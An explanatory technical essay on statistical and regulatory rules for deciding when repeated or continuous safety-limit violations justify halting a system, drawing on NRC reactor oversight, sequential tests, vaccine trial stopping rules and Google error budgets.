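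The NRC handles violations outside the colour system if they were deliberate, obstructed the regulator or had actual safety consequences, because risk alone does not show how serious they are. The agency gives them severity levels from I, the most serious, to IV. Within any 12 months, one violation at level I or II, or two at level III, can lead to a follow-up inspection. So can three at level IV in the same category, such as deliberate violations. A deliberate violation can therefore count towards a follow-up inspection even if it barely affected the risk of an accident.

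### When a finding stops counting

Until May 2023, a significant finding stayed in the matrix for at least four quarters. The NRC then removed the minimum, and a finding now counts until inspectors are satisfied with the owner's response. That can take a few months if the owner deals with the causes quickly, or years otherwise.

This gives owners an incentive to correct problems promptly, which a fixed period does not, but it makes the matrix worse at detecting repetition. Suppose a plant receives a Yellow finding in January, resolves it by June and receives another in October. Under the old rule, both findings would have counted in October, and the plant would have entered column 4. Under the new rule, it would be in column 3 both times. If the two findings had the same cause, the inspectors were probably wrong to be satisfied in June.

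A performance indicator can return to Green without any improvement in how the owner runs the plant, because a trip drops out of the calculation after four quarters. To keep this from ending the NRC's response, staff open a substitute finding of the indicator's original colour and keep it open until they have completed the inspection.

The NRC counts a finding from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors present it to the owner, even if the agency decides its colour months later. Two findings can therefore overlap even if the owner resolved the first before inspectors identified the second. In the manual's example, a plant resolves a Yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter, and in March inspectors identify another problem, which the NRC later rates Yellow. The second finding counts from 1 January, so the plant goes into column 4. If the owner had resolved the first finding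 on 31 December, the plant would have been in column 3.

Leaving column 4 takes longer. Even after the NRC closes the findings, it keeps the plant there until inspectors verify the improvements the owner agreed to make. It can then continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years.

### Whether the counts predict serious trouble

In 2025, 90 of the 95 American reactors in the process were in column 1, the top category, and the other five were in column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The new criteria for columns 3 and 4 would not have changed that year's results. The matrix does not show which of the 90 is most likely to have a serious problem.

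The NRC argues that the process has worked. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners voted to reduce routine inspections, and NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites clear evidence that the performance of American plants has improved since 2000. This is the agency's own assessment of the whole industry. Plants could have become safer through better equipment or management even if the colours did not identify the worst ones well.

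A better test would be to compare plants that received White or Yellow results with plants that did not, and see which group had serious events more often over the next few years. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since the process began, so the comparison would have to use less serious events. The result would also be hard to interpret, because the NRC inspects badly rated plants more closely in order to improve them. A weak correlation could mean either that the ratings are uninformative or that the closer inspections work.

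The counts also miss problems that nobody has found, such as the corrosion that went unnoticed for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. This limitation may become more important because the March 2026 decision, together with other changes, reduces routine inspection hours by 38%. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC has also revised how inspectors decide which observations to treat as deficiencies, effective 18 May 2026. NRC staff said that the proposed screening changes would affect only how the agency documents findings of very low significance, and that owners would still have to correct any violations.

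But most findings in the cross-cutting counts are of very low significance. If the number of findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, a site that would once have had 20 human-performance findings in a year would have about 12, well below the threshold for a theme. The real reduction may be smaller, since the NRC says it is concentrating on the most important risks. Even so, the agency would need to allow for the change in inspection before treating a fall in findings as evidence of better performance.

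## How many violations are enough evidence to halt

The NRC's thresholds for trips and findings base the response on a count, but the count depends partly on chance. A sound system can have three violations in a month when a dangerous one has none. Statisticians therefore treat the count as evidence of the system's underlying violation rate, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose one violation per 1,000 hours is tolerable and three are not. Suppose also that violations occur independently and at a steady average rate, which makes them a *Poisson process*. If the average number in a period is m, the chance of exactly n violations is:

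e^(−m) × mⁿ ÷ n!

Here e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (0! counts as 1). For a period of 1,000 hours, the formula gives these chances:

| Violations in 1,000 hours | If the true rate is 1 | If the true rate is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 57.7% |

A rule of halting at three violations in 1,000 hours would therefore stop a tolerable system in about 8% of 1,000-hour periods and fail to stop an intolerable one in about 42%.

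Halting at two violations instead gives 26% false halts and 20% missed halts, and halting at four gives 2% and 65%. A longer record reduces the combined error rate. Halting at six violations in 3,000 hours gives 8% false halts and 12% missed halts. But even at the intolerable rate, the sixth violation takes 2,000 hours on average, twice as long as the third.

Operators can halt the system at the third violation without waiting for the period to end, because nothing later can change the test's result. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves that, in testing for medical side effects, stopping at the event that decides the result leaves the test as powerful as waiting for the full sample.

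### Why repeated checks cause false halts

The 8% applies to one period. Over twelve periods in a row, a little more than a year of continuous running, a tolerable system has a 63% chance of at least one false halt. (Repetition also catches bad systems. An intolerable one has only an 8% chance of surviving three periods.)

The same problem arises when an analyst keeps one growing record and applies an ordinary significance test to it each week. Such a test normally has a 5% chance of rejecting a tolerable system only if the analyst looks once. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that using the standard cutoff at every look raises the overall chance of a false rejection above 5%. That chance is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks, and with unlimited looks a false halt eventually becomes certain.

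One remedy is to schedule reviews of the data in advance and use stricter cutoffs, especially for the early reviews. This suits a clinical trial with two interim reviews better than a machine whose operators want to react to each violation as it happens.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, has no fixed period. After every violation and every quiet hour, the analyst compares how well the two candidate rates explain the record so far. With n violations in t thousand hours, the comparison is:

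likelihood ratio = 3ⁿ × e^(−2t)

Each violation triples the ratio, because it is three times as likely at the higher rate. Each hour without a violation reduces it by about 0.2%, so about 550 such hours offset one violation.

The permitted errors determine when to stop. For 5% false halts and 10% missed halts, Wald's approximation is to halt when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and to clear the system when the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. Taking logarithms turns these into two parallel lines:

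- halt when violations exceed about 2.63 + 1.82t
- clear the system when violations fall below about 1.82t − 2.05

| Violations so far | Halt if the latest came within | Clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,126 hours |
| 1 | Never | 1,675 hours |
| 2 | Never | 2,224 hours |
| 3 | 203 hours | 2,773 hours |
| 4 | 752 hours | 3,323 hours |
| 5 | 1,301 hours | 3,872 hours |

Under Wald's test, three violations in quick succession are enough to halt the system, but at 1,000 hours it takes five. If the third violation came at hour 900, the test would call for continued monitoring, whereas the simple rule would require a halt.

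The test takes a little over 2,000 hours on average to reach a decision, whichever of the two rates is true. A test with a fixed period takes about 4,000 hours for similar error rates. Because violations come in whole numbers, the ratio usually overshoots 18, so the actual rate of false halts is closer to 3.5% than 5%. Decisions take longest when the true rate is between one and three, where neither answer is clearly right.

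Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied the method, with the same 5% and 10% error rates, to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. They adjusted for how ill each patient was and looked for hospitals where the odds of death within 30 days had doubled. Across 83 hospital-years, the test flagged all five that the state's own analysis had identified as outliers, plus one other. The study was retrospective, so it did not halt any surgery. However, the public had waited at least two years to learn of the first bad year at a surgical programme that was later suspended. Running the test continuously could have alerted the hospital much sooner.

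### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Wald's test ends with a decision, but a system that passes will usually keep running. If its operators start a new test after each pass, every test adds another chance of a false halt. Recently developed *anytime-valid* tests let operators keep testing indefinitely with a single limit on the total probability of a false halt.

These tests use a running score called an *e-process*. If the system is tolerable, the score averages at most 1 whenever the analyst chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the data (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). A gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. For the same reason, a tolerable system has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however often anyone checks.

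Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process. Halting at 20 instead of 18 raises the halting line only slightly, to 2.73 + 1.82t, and the line for clearing the system disappears. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same rule to automatic control systems while they run, raising an alarm when the e-process reaches 1 divided by the permitted false alarm rate. This threshold can be stricter than necessary, and *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) looks for lower thresholds that still keep false alarms within the permitted rate.

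The simple version needs a known tolerable rate, which may change with workload. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) avoids this need by comparing two versions of a program that run at the same time. Heavy traffic produces more errors in both, but if the new version serves half the users and is no worse, it should still produce about half the errors. The test uses only which version each error came from. It averages over many possible differences between the versions, so engineers do not have to choose one intolerable rate in advance.

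Netflix uses sequential tests to stop faulty software releases automatically. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests caught bugs before full release, without a developer having to watch. A false halt at Netflix delays an update, so these results are weaker evidence about reactors or aircraft, where stopping can be dangerous.

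### Rates that worsen over time

A lifetime guarantee can greatly delay a halt when a good system deteriorates. Suppose a system has ten violations in its first 10,000 hours, exactly the tolerable rate, and the rate then triples. The earlier hours without violations have lowered the e-process's score so much that it would take, on average, more than 9,000 further hours to trigger a halt.

A *cumulative-sum chart* prevents this build-up of credit. In the running example, the score rises by 1 with each violation and falls by 1.82 per 1,000 hours, but never goes below zero. *Severe head injury in children* used such a chart for deaths in intensive care in England and Wales, resetting the score to zero so that earlier good results could not hide later bad ones. It drew limits for 5% and 1% error rates, which correspond roughly to the two rows below.

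| Halt when the score reaches | Average time to halt if the rate is 3 | Average time between false halts if the rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.63 | 1,800 hours | 24,000 hours |
| 4.19 | 3,100 hours | 150,000 hours |

The higher limit makes false halts about six times rarer but takes 1,300 hours longer to detect an intolerable system. Neither limit caps the lifetime chance of a false halt, because a chart that repeatedly discards evidence of good performance will eventually halt every system. Such a chart is probably still the better choice for equipment that wears out. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* attributes the popularity of these charts partly to their ability to detect small, persistent changes, which a count that restarts each month can easily miss.

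### A stopping rule in a vaccine trial

Merck's trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq had a well-documented rule for stopping after too many harmful events. An earlier vaccine, RotaShield, had left the American market in 1999 after researchers linked it to about one extra case of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, per 10,000 recipients. Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants and gave half of them a placebo. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design.

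An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to and reconsidered the trial after every one. The designers modelled cases in each group as a Poisson process, so if the vaccine was harmless, each case was equally likely to come from either group. The board could recommend stopping once the excess in the vaccine group was statistically significant at the ordinary level, and six vaccine cases with no placebo cases would have been enough. A second boundary covered the week after each dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. Three vaccine cases and no placebo cases in that period would have crossed it.

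The designers chose not to correct for repeated looks at the data, so as to err towards stopping. Their simulations gave a 6% chance of stopping the trial of a harmless vaccine. For a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk, the chance was 85% or 91%, depending on which study of RotaShield they used. These error rates are close to those in the Wald example, although they come from the sponsor's own simulations. In the trial itself, the two groups had similar risks.

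The board combined the boundary with clinical opinion, which left room for judgement. The boundary also depended on an accurate count. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and fewer than 0.1% of infants were lost to follow-up.

### How costs move the threshold

Error rates of 5% and 10% are conventions. Matheny and colleagues say the choice should depend on how much an organisation wants to avoid missing a real problem and on what it costs to investigate each alert. Those costs can set the threshold directly. Halting has the lower expected cost when:

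likelihood ratio > (cost of a false halt ÷ cost of a missed halt) × (chance tolerable ÷ chance intolerable)

The chances on the right are the ones estimated before counting any violations, and they matter more than people often expect. Suppose one system in ten is intolerable. Among 1,000 systems, halting any with three or more violations in 1,000 hours would stop about 72 of the 900 tolerable ones and 58 of the 100 intolerable ones, so more than half of the halts would be false. A system with exactly three violations would have only a 29% chance of being intolerable.

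Whether to halt it anyway depends on the costs:

| Cost of a missed halt, relative to a false one | Violations in 1,000 hours that justify a halt |
|---|---|
| One-fifth | 6 |
| Equal | 4 |
| 10 times | 2 |
| 25 times | 1 |
| 100 times | 0 |

The last row shows that 1,000 hours without a violation are not enough to justify running the system. The chance that the system is intolerable has fallen from 10% to 1.5%, but running an intolerable system would cause 100 times as much loss as stopping it, so the expected loss from running is still larger. Such a system should not be in service until its owner has better evidence.

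The table assumes that operators must either halt or carry on, but they can often take a cheaper step, such as reducing power or testing more often. The cost estimates are also open to argument, particularly when the owner pays for a false halt and the public suffers from a missed one.

### When one violation is enough

If a violation could be catastrophic, its tolerable rate is far below one per 1,000 hours, and a single violation is strong evidence for halting. Suppose the tolerable rate is one per million hours and the intolerable rate is one per 10,000. A first violation after 1,000 hours then gives a likelihood ratio of about 91, five times the threshold for halting in Wald's test.

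For less serious events, it can be better to wait for more evidence before halting. The *maximised* version of Wald's test, which American researchers have used to monitor new vaccines weekly, compares the tolerable rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, note that this test can raise an alarm after a single event if it occurs early enough. With one of their settings, the event would have to occur within the first ten hours of the running example. They consider an alarm after one event appropriate for some early clinical trials but not for products already on the market.

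When the true risk was twice the expected level, requiring at least three events before an alarm raised the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and cut the average time to an alarm by about 5%. But when the risk was ten times the expected level, the same requirement made the alarm about 18% slower. The suggested minimum of three to six events is reasonable only if the first two are survivable.

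A single violation can also reveal a defect that other units share. If investigators trace one vehicle's brake failure to a wiring error in all 500 vehicles of a fleet, they know that the other 499 can fail in the same way. The same applies to copies of one AI model. Whether to halt every unit then depends on how soon the conditions that trigger the defect will recur.

The reverse argument, that a violation stops counting once its cause is fixed, needs more caution. A successful repair does make earlier violations less relevant. But an operator who restarts the count after every repair will never reach three, and NASA's engineers repeatedly thought they had fixed the O-rings. It would be safer to restart the count only after tests have confirmed the repair.

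### Violations that come in clusters

The calculations above assume that violations are independent. If each fault instead causes a burst of three violations, and faults occur once every 3,000 hours, the average rate is still the tolerable one violation per 1,000 hours. But the rule of three now causes a false halt in 28% of periods instead of 8%, because one fault is enough to trigger it. With Wald's test, the overall chance of a false halt rises from about 3.5% to about 16%. A burst in the first 203 hours would halt the system at once, and a later one could do so in combination with further bursts.

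To check whether violations follow a Poisson process, analysts can divide the variance of the counts from many periods by their average. The result should be about 1 for a Poisson process, and it is 3 in this example. If it is well above 1, analysts can count bursts instead of individual violations and set thresholds for bursts. They should define a burst before seeing the data, for example as violations with the same cause within 24 hours, so that an owner can't describe a bad month as one long episode.

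Counting each burst as one event corrects the statistics but doesn't measure harm. Three pumps may fail together from one cause, but that is much more dangerous than one pump failing three times.

### What a short record can establish

A record of no violations in 1,000 hours does not prove a system safe, because a system with an intolerable rate of 3 per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of the same record. Three violations in that time are hardly more informative, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 hours.

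An American nuclear industry programme set three triggers for diesel generators that were supposed to work at least 95% of the time: three failures in 20 attempts, five in 50 or eight in 100. Reaching any of these required corrective action, but not a shutdown. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, three failures in 20 attempts meant a 96% probability that the generator was below its target.

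But a generator with two failures in 20, which reached no trigger, still had an 85% probability of being below target. A generator that worked only 90% of the time would avoid the first trigger in about 68% of sets of 20. The NRC concluded that reaching a trigger was good evidence of a bad generator, but that a bad generator could take a long time to reach one, leaving the plant vulnerable in the meantime. It stopped letting its inspectors accept the triggers as proof of reliability.

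An earlier NRC proposal had a better response to weak evidence. As NRC's *Item B-56* explains, two failures in a generator's last 20 attempts would have led to more frequent testing, to detect any real change sooner. The owner would have had to improve the generator if its reliability was below 95%, and to repair it and prove the repair had worked if reliability was below 90%.

### Per hour or per task

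The generator triggers are based on failures per attempt because a standby generator is switched off most of the time, so a failure rate per hour would make it look almost perfect. Failures per hour is the natural measure for equipment that runs continuously, such as a cooling pump. The NRC's indicator for reactor trips also uses hours, counting only those when the chain reaction is running.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two systems each run for 1,000 hours:

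| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 200 | 4,000 |
| Violations per 1,000 hours | 2 | 4 |
| Violations per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 1 |

A limit of three violations per 1,000 hours would halt only B, while the same limit per 1,000 tasks would halt only A. If violations can happen only during a task, the rate per task is a better measure of the system's reliability. But people living nearby are exposed to all four of B's violations, however much work it did, so a limit on the total may also be necessary.

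An owner can easily dilute either measure by adding idle hours or trivial tasks, which can halve the rate without preventing any violations. The bypass study's risk adjustment offers a partial solution. It compared deaths with the number expected for those particular patients. A regulator could similarly compare violations with the number expected for the work a system did, provided someone other than the owner estimates the expected number.

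The expected number of violations can go out of date. When researchers at the US Vaccine Safety Datalink tested their methods on whooping-cough vaccines, the older type seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes the result to a strong trend in recorded seizures over time, which most likely came from better data collection. Similarly, a test that keeps using an old baseline could trigger a halt when a system has only become better at recording its violations.

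## Limits on continuous violations

The tests in the previous section count separate events. A temperature that drifts over its limit may stay there for a minute or a day, but it counts as one violation either way. One ten-hour excursion therefore looks better than ten one-minute excursions, although it lasts 60 times as long as all ten combined.

For a quantity x(t) with an upper limit L, the excess e(t) is x(t) − L while the quantity is above the limit, and zero otherwise. Engineers can set limits on several measures of it:

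- time above the limit: the total time for which e(t) is greater than zero
- peak excess: the largest value of e(t)
- integrated excess: ∫ e(t) dt, the area between the curve and the limit
- cumulative damage: ∫ d(e(t)) dt, where d is how fast an excess of that size harms the equipment

Suppose the bearing in pump A runs 2°C over its limit for ten hours, while the bearing in pump B runs 30°C over its limit ten times, for one minute each time. Suppose also that damage grows with the square of the excess temperature.

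| Measure | Pump A | Pump B | Worse pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of excursions | 1 | 10 | B |
| Time above the limit | 600 minutes | 10 minutes | A |
| Peak excess | 2°C | 30°C | B |
| Integrated excess | 1,200 degree-minutes | 300 degree-minutes | A |
| Damage, in arbitrary units | 2,400 | 9,000 | B |

Cumulative damage is the most useful measure, but calculating it requires d, which engineers often don't know. The simpler measures approximate it. Time above the limit is accurate if every excess does the same harm per minute, and integrated excess is accurate if the harm per minute is proportional to the size of the excess.

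### Penalty minutes in a reactor core

One nuclear example is the limit on how unevenly a reactor produces power along the height of its core. The *axial flux difference* is roughly the power from the top half minus the power from the bottom half, as a percentage of full power. If the top half produces 47% of full power and the bottom half 53%, the difference is −6%.

A large difference can overheat one end of the fuel. It also leaves xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, unevenly distributed, which distorts the power later. *Axial Flux Difference*, an online engineering guide, describes how some plants control both effects by keeping the difference within a band around a target value, for example five percentage points either side.

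Specification 3.2.3A in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* sets out what happens when the difference leaves the band:

| Reactor power | Time allowed outside the band | If operators exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 15 minutes | Cut power below 90% within 15 minutes |
| 50% to 90% | 1 penalty hour in the previous 24 hours | Cut power below 50% within 30 minutes |
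| 15% to 50% | No limit, but each minute adds half a penalty minute | – |

Between 50% and 90% power, each minute outside the band adds one penalty minute. At 40% power, it adds half a penalty minute. Suppose a crew spends 30 minutes outside the band at 80% power, starting at 08:00, and another 50 minutes outside it at 40% power that afternoon. The total is 30 + (50 × 0.5) = 55 penalty minutes. The crew can then spend five more minutes outside the band at 80% power, or ten at 40%. The morning's minutes drop out of the total between 08:00 and 08:30 the next day, leaving 25 penalty minutes.

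Three hours outside the band at 40% power would add 90 penalty minutes. This is allowed, but if the crew then raised power above 50%, they would immediately have to bring it down again. The NRC made this explicit in one plant's licence by barring a return above 50% after more than two hours outside the band in the preceding 24 hours.

The penalty total measures only time, so being one percentage point outside the band adds the same penalty per minute as being five points outside. The NRC therefore sets outer limits between 50% and 90% power. If the plant crosses one, the crew must cut power to below 50% within 30 minutes, however few penalty minutes they have used. The NRC also allows up to 16 hours outside the band without penalty while workers calibrate the detectors, provided the plant stays within the outer limits.

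Plants can instead use the control method in specification 3.2.3B, which has no penalty minutes. At 50% power or more, a plant must respond to any excursion beyond the method's limits by cutting power below 50% within 30 minutes. This rule is easier to follow, but it requires the same response to a brief excursion as to a long one.

### Responses that match the size of the excess

When some quantities exceed their limits, the NRC requires operators to cut power in proportion to the excess. One is the *heat flux hot channel factor*, which compares the hottest point in the core with the average. If it is 4% over its limit, operators using one of the standard methods must reduce power by at least 4% within 15 minutes. They then have 72 hours to lower certain automatic trip settings by the same percentage, so that the reactor would trip at a lower power.

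Another is the *quadrant power tilt ratio*, which is the power in the highest-power quarter of the core divided by the average power per quarter. If the ratio exceeds its limit of 1.02, operators have two hours to reduce power to at least 3% below full power for every 0.01 the ratio is above 1.00. At a ratio of 1.03, for example, power must be at least 9% below full power. The required reduction still jumps at the limit, from zero at exactly 1.02 to more than 6% just above it.

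Operators of boiling-water reactors must keep the lowest *critical power ratio* in the core above an operating limit. This ratio is the power at which a fuel assembly would start to lose effective cooling by water, divided by its actual power. If the lowest ratio falls below the limit, the NRC gives operators two hours to restore it. If they can't, they have four more hours to bring the reactor below 25% power, where the ratio is normally above 3.5.

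This tolerance is possible because the operating limit includes a margin. Suppose the safety limit is 1.07 and the worst expected disturbance would reduce the ratio by 0.20, which makes the operating limit 1.27. At 1.25, the fuel is still adequately cooled, and the ratio would fall below the safety limit only if a severe disturbance occurred before operators restored the ratio. The NRC accepts the two-hour limit because this is unlikely. If such disturbances happened once a year, the chance of one within the full six hours would be about 1 in 1,460.

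The rule allows two hours to respond whether the ratio is 1.10 or 1.25, although a ratio of 1.10 leaves much less room for a disturbance. A response time that shortened as the ratio fell would match the danger better but would make the rule more complicated.

### Fatigue damage

Fatigue damage in metal is permanent, so the limits on it cover a component's whole life. When a reactor heats up, cools down or trips, the change in temperature stretches and compresses its thick metal parts. Enough repetitions can start a crack. Engineers commonly add up the damage with *Miner's rule*:

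fatigue usage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles of one kind that the part has been through, and N₁ is the number it could withstand if it went through no other kind. Designers normally keep the total below 1, and American reactor owners have to track the cycles that count towards it.

Suppose a pipe nozzle could survive 1,000 full heat-ups and cooldowns, or 10,000 of the smaller temperature swings that follow a trip. After 150 heat-ups and cooldowns and 1,200 trips, its fatigue usage is 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27. The trips account for almost half of the total, although each does only a tenth as much damage as a full heat-up and cooldown.

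The rule ignores the order of the cycles. A severe load early on can start a crack that milder loads then extend, while the same loads in the opposite order might do less harm. Designers partly compensate by using cautious values of N.

A rolling 24-hour window is better suited to the axial flux difference than to fatigue. The most important xenon isotope has a half-life of about nine hours, so most of the effect of a brief imbalance fades within a day or so. The same window would make no sense for fatigue, because damage from a trip 20 years ago still counts.

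### Error budgets for software

Software companies set similar limits on unreliability. If a service should work 99.9% of the time over 30 days, it has an *error budget* of 0.1% of that period, or 43.2 minutes of complete failure. Partial failures count in proportion, so if 1% of requests fail, the budget lasts three days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to respond before the budget runs out. (An SLO, or service level objective, is the reliability target.) The *burn rate* is how fast a service is using its budget, with 1 being the rate that would use it up in exactly 30 days. Google suggests these starting points:

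| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Time to use a full budget at that rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 50 hours | Alert an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 5 days | Alert an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 30 days | Create a ticket for a working day |

A complete failure uses 2% of the budget in 52 seconds, so it triggers the first alert almost at once. The core damage risk budgets described earlier also require early action, with extra precautions compulsory once a tenth of the budget is used.

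Google has described an escalation policy in which automated alerts come first and reliability engineers then ask the software's developers for help. If the 30-day error budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the engineers block new releases. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* is stricter and stops most changes and releases as soon as the service exceeds its budget for the previous four weeks, whether or not anyone has found the cause. Its stated aim is to let teams concentrate on reliability, not to punish them.

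In both cases the service keeps running. Blocking releases removes a common source of new faults, and users can still use whatever works. Operators of a reactor with a faulty generator have no equivalent option, although stopping other maintenance work comes close.

Blocking releases has risks too. Google (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. Those releases may exhaust the budget again and lead to another freeze.

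Error budgets work badly for services with few users or very strict targets. A service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target can have only seven failed requests in 30 days, so a single failure uses about 14% of the budget. With a target of 99.999%, a complete failure would exhaust the budget in 26 seconds, probably before anyone received an alert. Google concludes that the only way to meet such a target is to design the system so that complete failures are extremely unlikely. The same reasoning applies to any violation that could cause a disaster within seconds.

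### Scoring how badly a rule is broken

Some rules combine a limit with a time to recover, such as "if the temperature exceeds 100°C, it must return to 100°C or below within 15 minutes". *Signal temporal logic*, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for writing such rules. Later researchers added a score called *robustness*, which is positive if the system obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. If every reading changed by less than the size of the score, that result would stay the same.

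To score a rule that the temperature must never exceed L, analysts find the smallest value of L − x(t). For the rule with a 15-minute recovery time, they find the best margin in the 15 minutes following each moment, and then take the worst of those results:

score = minimum over t of [maximum of L − x(s), for s from t to t + 15]

Suppose readings taken every five minutes are 98, 103, 108, 104, 101 and 97°C, and the temperature then stays at 97°C. The score depends on the recovery time:

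| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Never exceed 100°C | −8 |
| Return to 100°C or below within 10 minutes | −3 |
| Return to 100°C or below within 15 minutes | −1 |
| Return to 100°C or below within 20 minutes | +2 |

The system only narrowly broke the 15-minute rule, because 15 minutes after the first high reading it was within 1°C of the limit. A simple pass or fail would not distinguish this from a system still at 130°C. Engineers use the score mainly in simulations, where they search for the conditions that make it lowest to find out how a design might fail.

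The standard score alone would be a poor basis for halting a system because it depends only on the worst moment. Ten more identical excursions would leave it unchanged. Some versions average over time instead, which again lets long, mild excursions outweigh short, severe ones. Rules that cover several quantities also need a common scale. If a rule limits both temperature and pressure, the score is the smaller of the two margins, so someone has to decide how many degrees are as serious as one unit of pressure.

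### Hard ceilings

A bearing that runs 2°C too hot for ten hours has the same integrated excess as one that runs 120°C too hot for ten minutes, though the first may be unharmed and the second destroyed. The usual remedy is to add a ceiling that applies immediately, however much of the accumulated allowance is left. The outer limits on the axial flux difference are ceilings of this kind.

Owners may still ask for brief exceptions to a limit. In 2005, General Electric told the NRC that a failed pressure regulator could make a boiling-water reactor breach a safety limit for a short time. The limit capped power at 25% whenever pressure was below 785 pounds per square inch, and the new analysis showed that pressure could fall below that level before the reactor had shut down. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the industry asked in July 2006 to change the explanatory text of the specifications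 to allow momentary violations of safety limits.

The NRC refused in August 2007. It said that any exception to a safety limit had to be in the specifications, and that in some cases the fuel might hold enough heat to cause damage. Owners eventually applied to lower the pressure in the limit instead, often to about 685 pounds per square inch, and 28 of the 34 American boiling-water reactors had received approval by the time UCS wrote. Keeping the limit absolute at a lower pressure is safer than a general exception for brief violations, provided the fuel calculations are valid at that pressure. UCS criticised the delay, since the first approvals came more than nine years after General Electric's report.

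### Windows that reset

If the penalty hour applied to each calendar day, a crew could run outside the band for two continuous hours, from 23:00 to 01:00, by using one hour from each day's allowance. With a rolling 24-hour window, the allowance would run out at midnight. Google recommends rolling windows for error budgets for a similar reason. With a fixed period, the response to an outage depends on the date, and a budget exhausted on the last day of the month is full again the next morning.

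With a rolling window, a crew could still use a full penalty hour every day of the year. A second limit over a longer window, such as five hours in 30 days, would stop this on the sixth day.

Long windows are also slow to clear. In Google's example, an alert based on the average error rate over 36 hours would start about two minutes into a complete failure but continue for the next 36 hours, even if engineers fixed the fault immediately. Google's solution is to require a high burn rate in both a long window, such as an hour, and a short one, such as five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do. In a safety-critical system, it would be sensible for the short window to end only the alarm and not reset the accumulated total.

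### Crossing back and forth

A rule can also require a response only after the system has been outside its limit for a minimum time. This filters out brief disturbances, but the timer restarts whenever the system returns within its limit. In another of Google's examples, an alert requires ten continuous minutes of errors, and a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The alert never triggers, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly budget. The ninth failure would exhaust the budget less than an hour and a half after the first began. Repair clocks that restart after each breakdown have the same flaw. Adding up the time over the limit, as penalty minutes do, avoids this flaw.

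Repeatedly crossing a limit can also inflate the count. A temperature that swings between 99°C and 101°C every two minutes exceeds a 100°C limit 30 times an hour. Engineers can prevent this by setting separate trip and reset levels, called *hysteresis*. If an excursion starts above 100°C and ends only below 97°C, the whole hour counts as one excursion. The gap between the levels should be larger than the normal fluctuation but small enough that the alarm clears once the system has recovered.

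Once a plant has exceeded its penalty hour, the NRC requires operators at 50% power or more to finish reducing power below 50%, even if the axial flux difference has already returned to its band. Without this rule, a crew could exceed the allowance, return to the band briefly and stay at high power.

Some brief spikes are harmless, and a filter can remove them without a timer. In boiling-water reactors, the number of neutrons can jump faster than the fuel heats up. The NRC describes an electronic filter that delays the neutron signal by slightly less than the fuel's delay, so that the signal more closely follows the heat reaching the fuel's metal casing. With a time constant of six seconds, for example, a jump of 20 percentage points raises the filtered signal by about three points if it lasts one second and about 17 if it lasts 12 seconds. The plant can then set its trip level closer to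 normal operation without tripping during routine valve tests.

### Measurement error near the limit

Small measurement errors near a limit can create false violations or hide real ones. Suppose the limit is 100°C and a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1°C. If the true temperature is steady at 99.5°C, about 31% of readings will be over the limit. If it is steady at 101°C, about 16% of readings will be under the limit.

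With the trip level at 98°C, a single reading would miss a true temperature of 100°C only about 2% of the time. But a system running safely at 97°C would now exceed the trip level on 16% of readings. A more accurate thermometer would allow a smaller margin with fewer false halts.

The NRC requires a margin like this for automatic protection so that the reactor trips before it reaches a safety limit, even if the instrument is slightly wrong. In the standard text for Westinghouse plants, the high-pressure trip is typically set at 2,385 pounds per square inch, and the NRC allows settings up to 2,396. Both are far below the safety limit of 2,735, which leaves room for the pressure to keep rising while the control rods fall.

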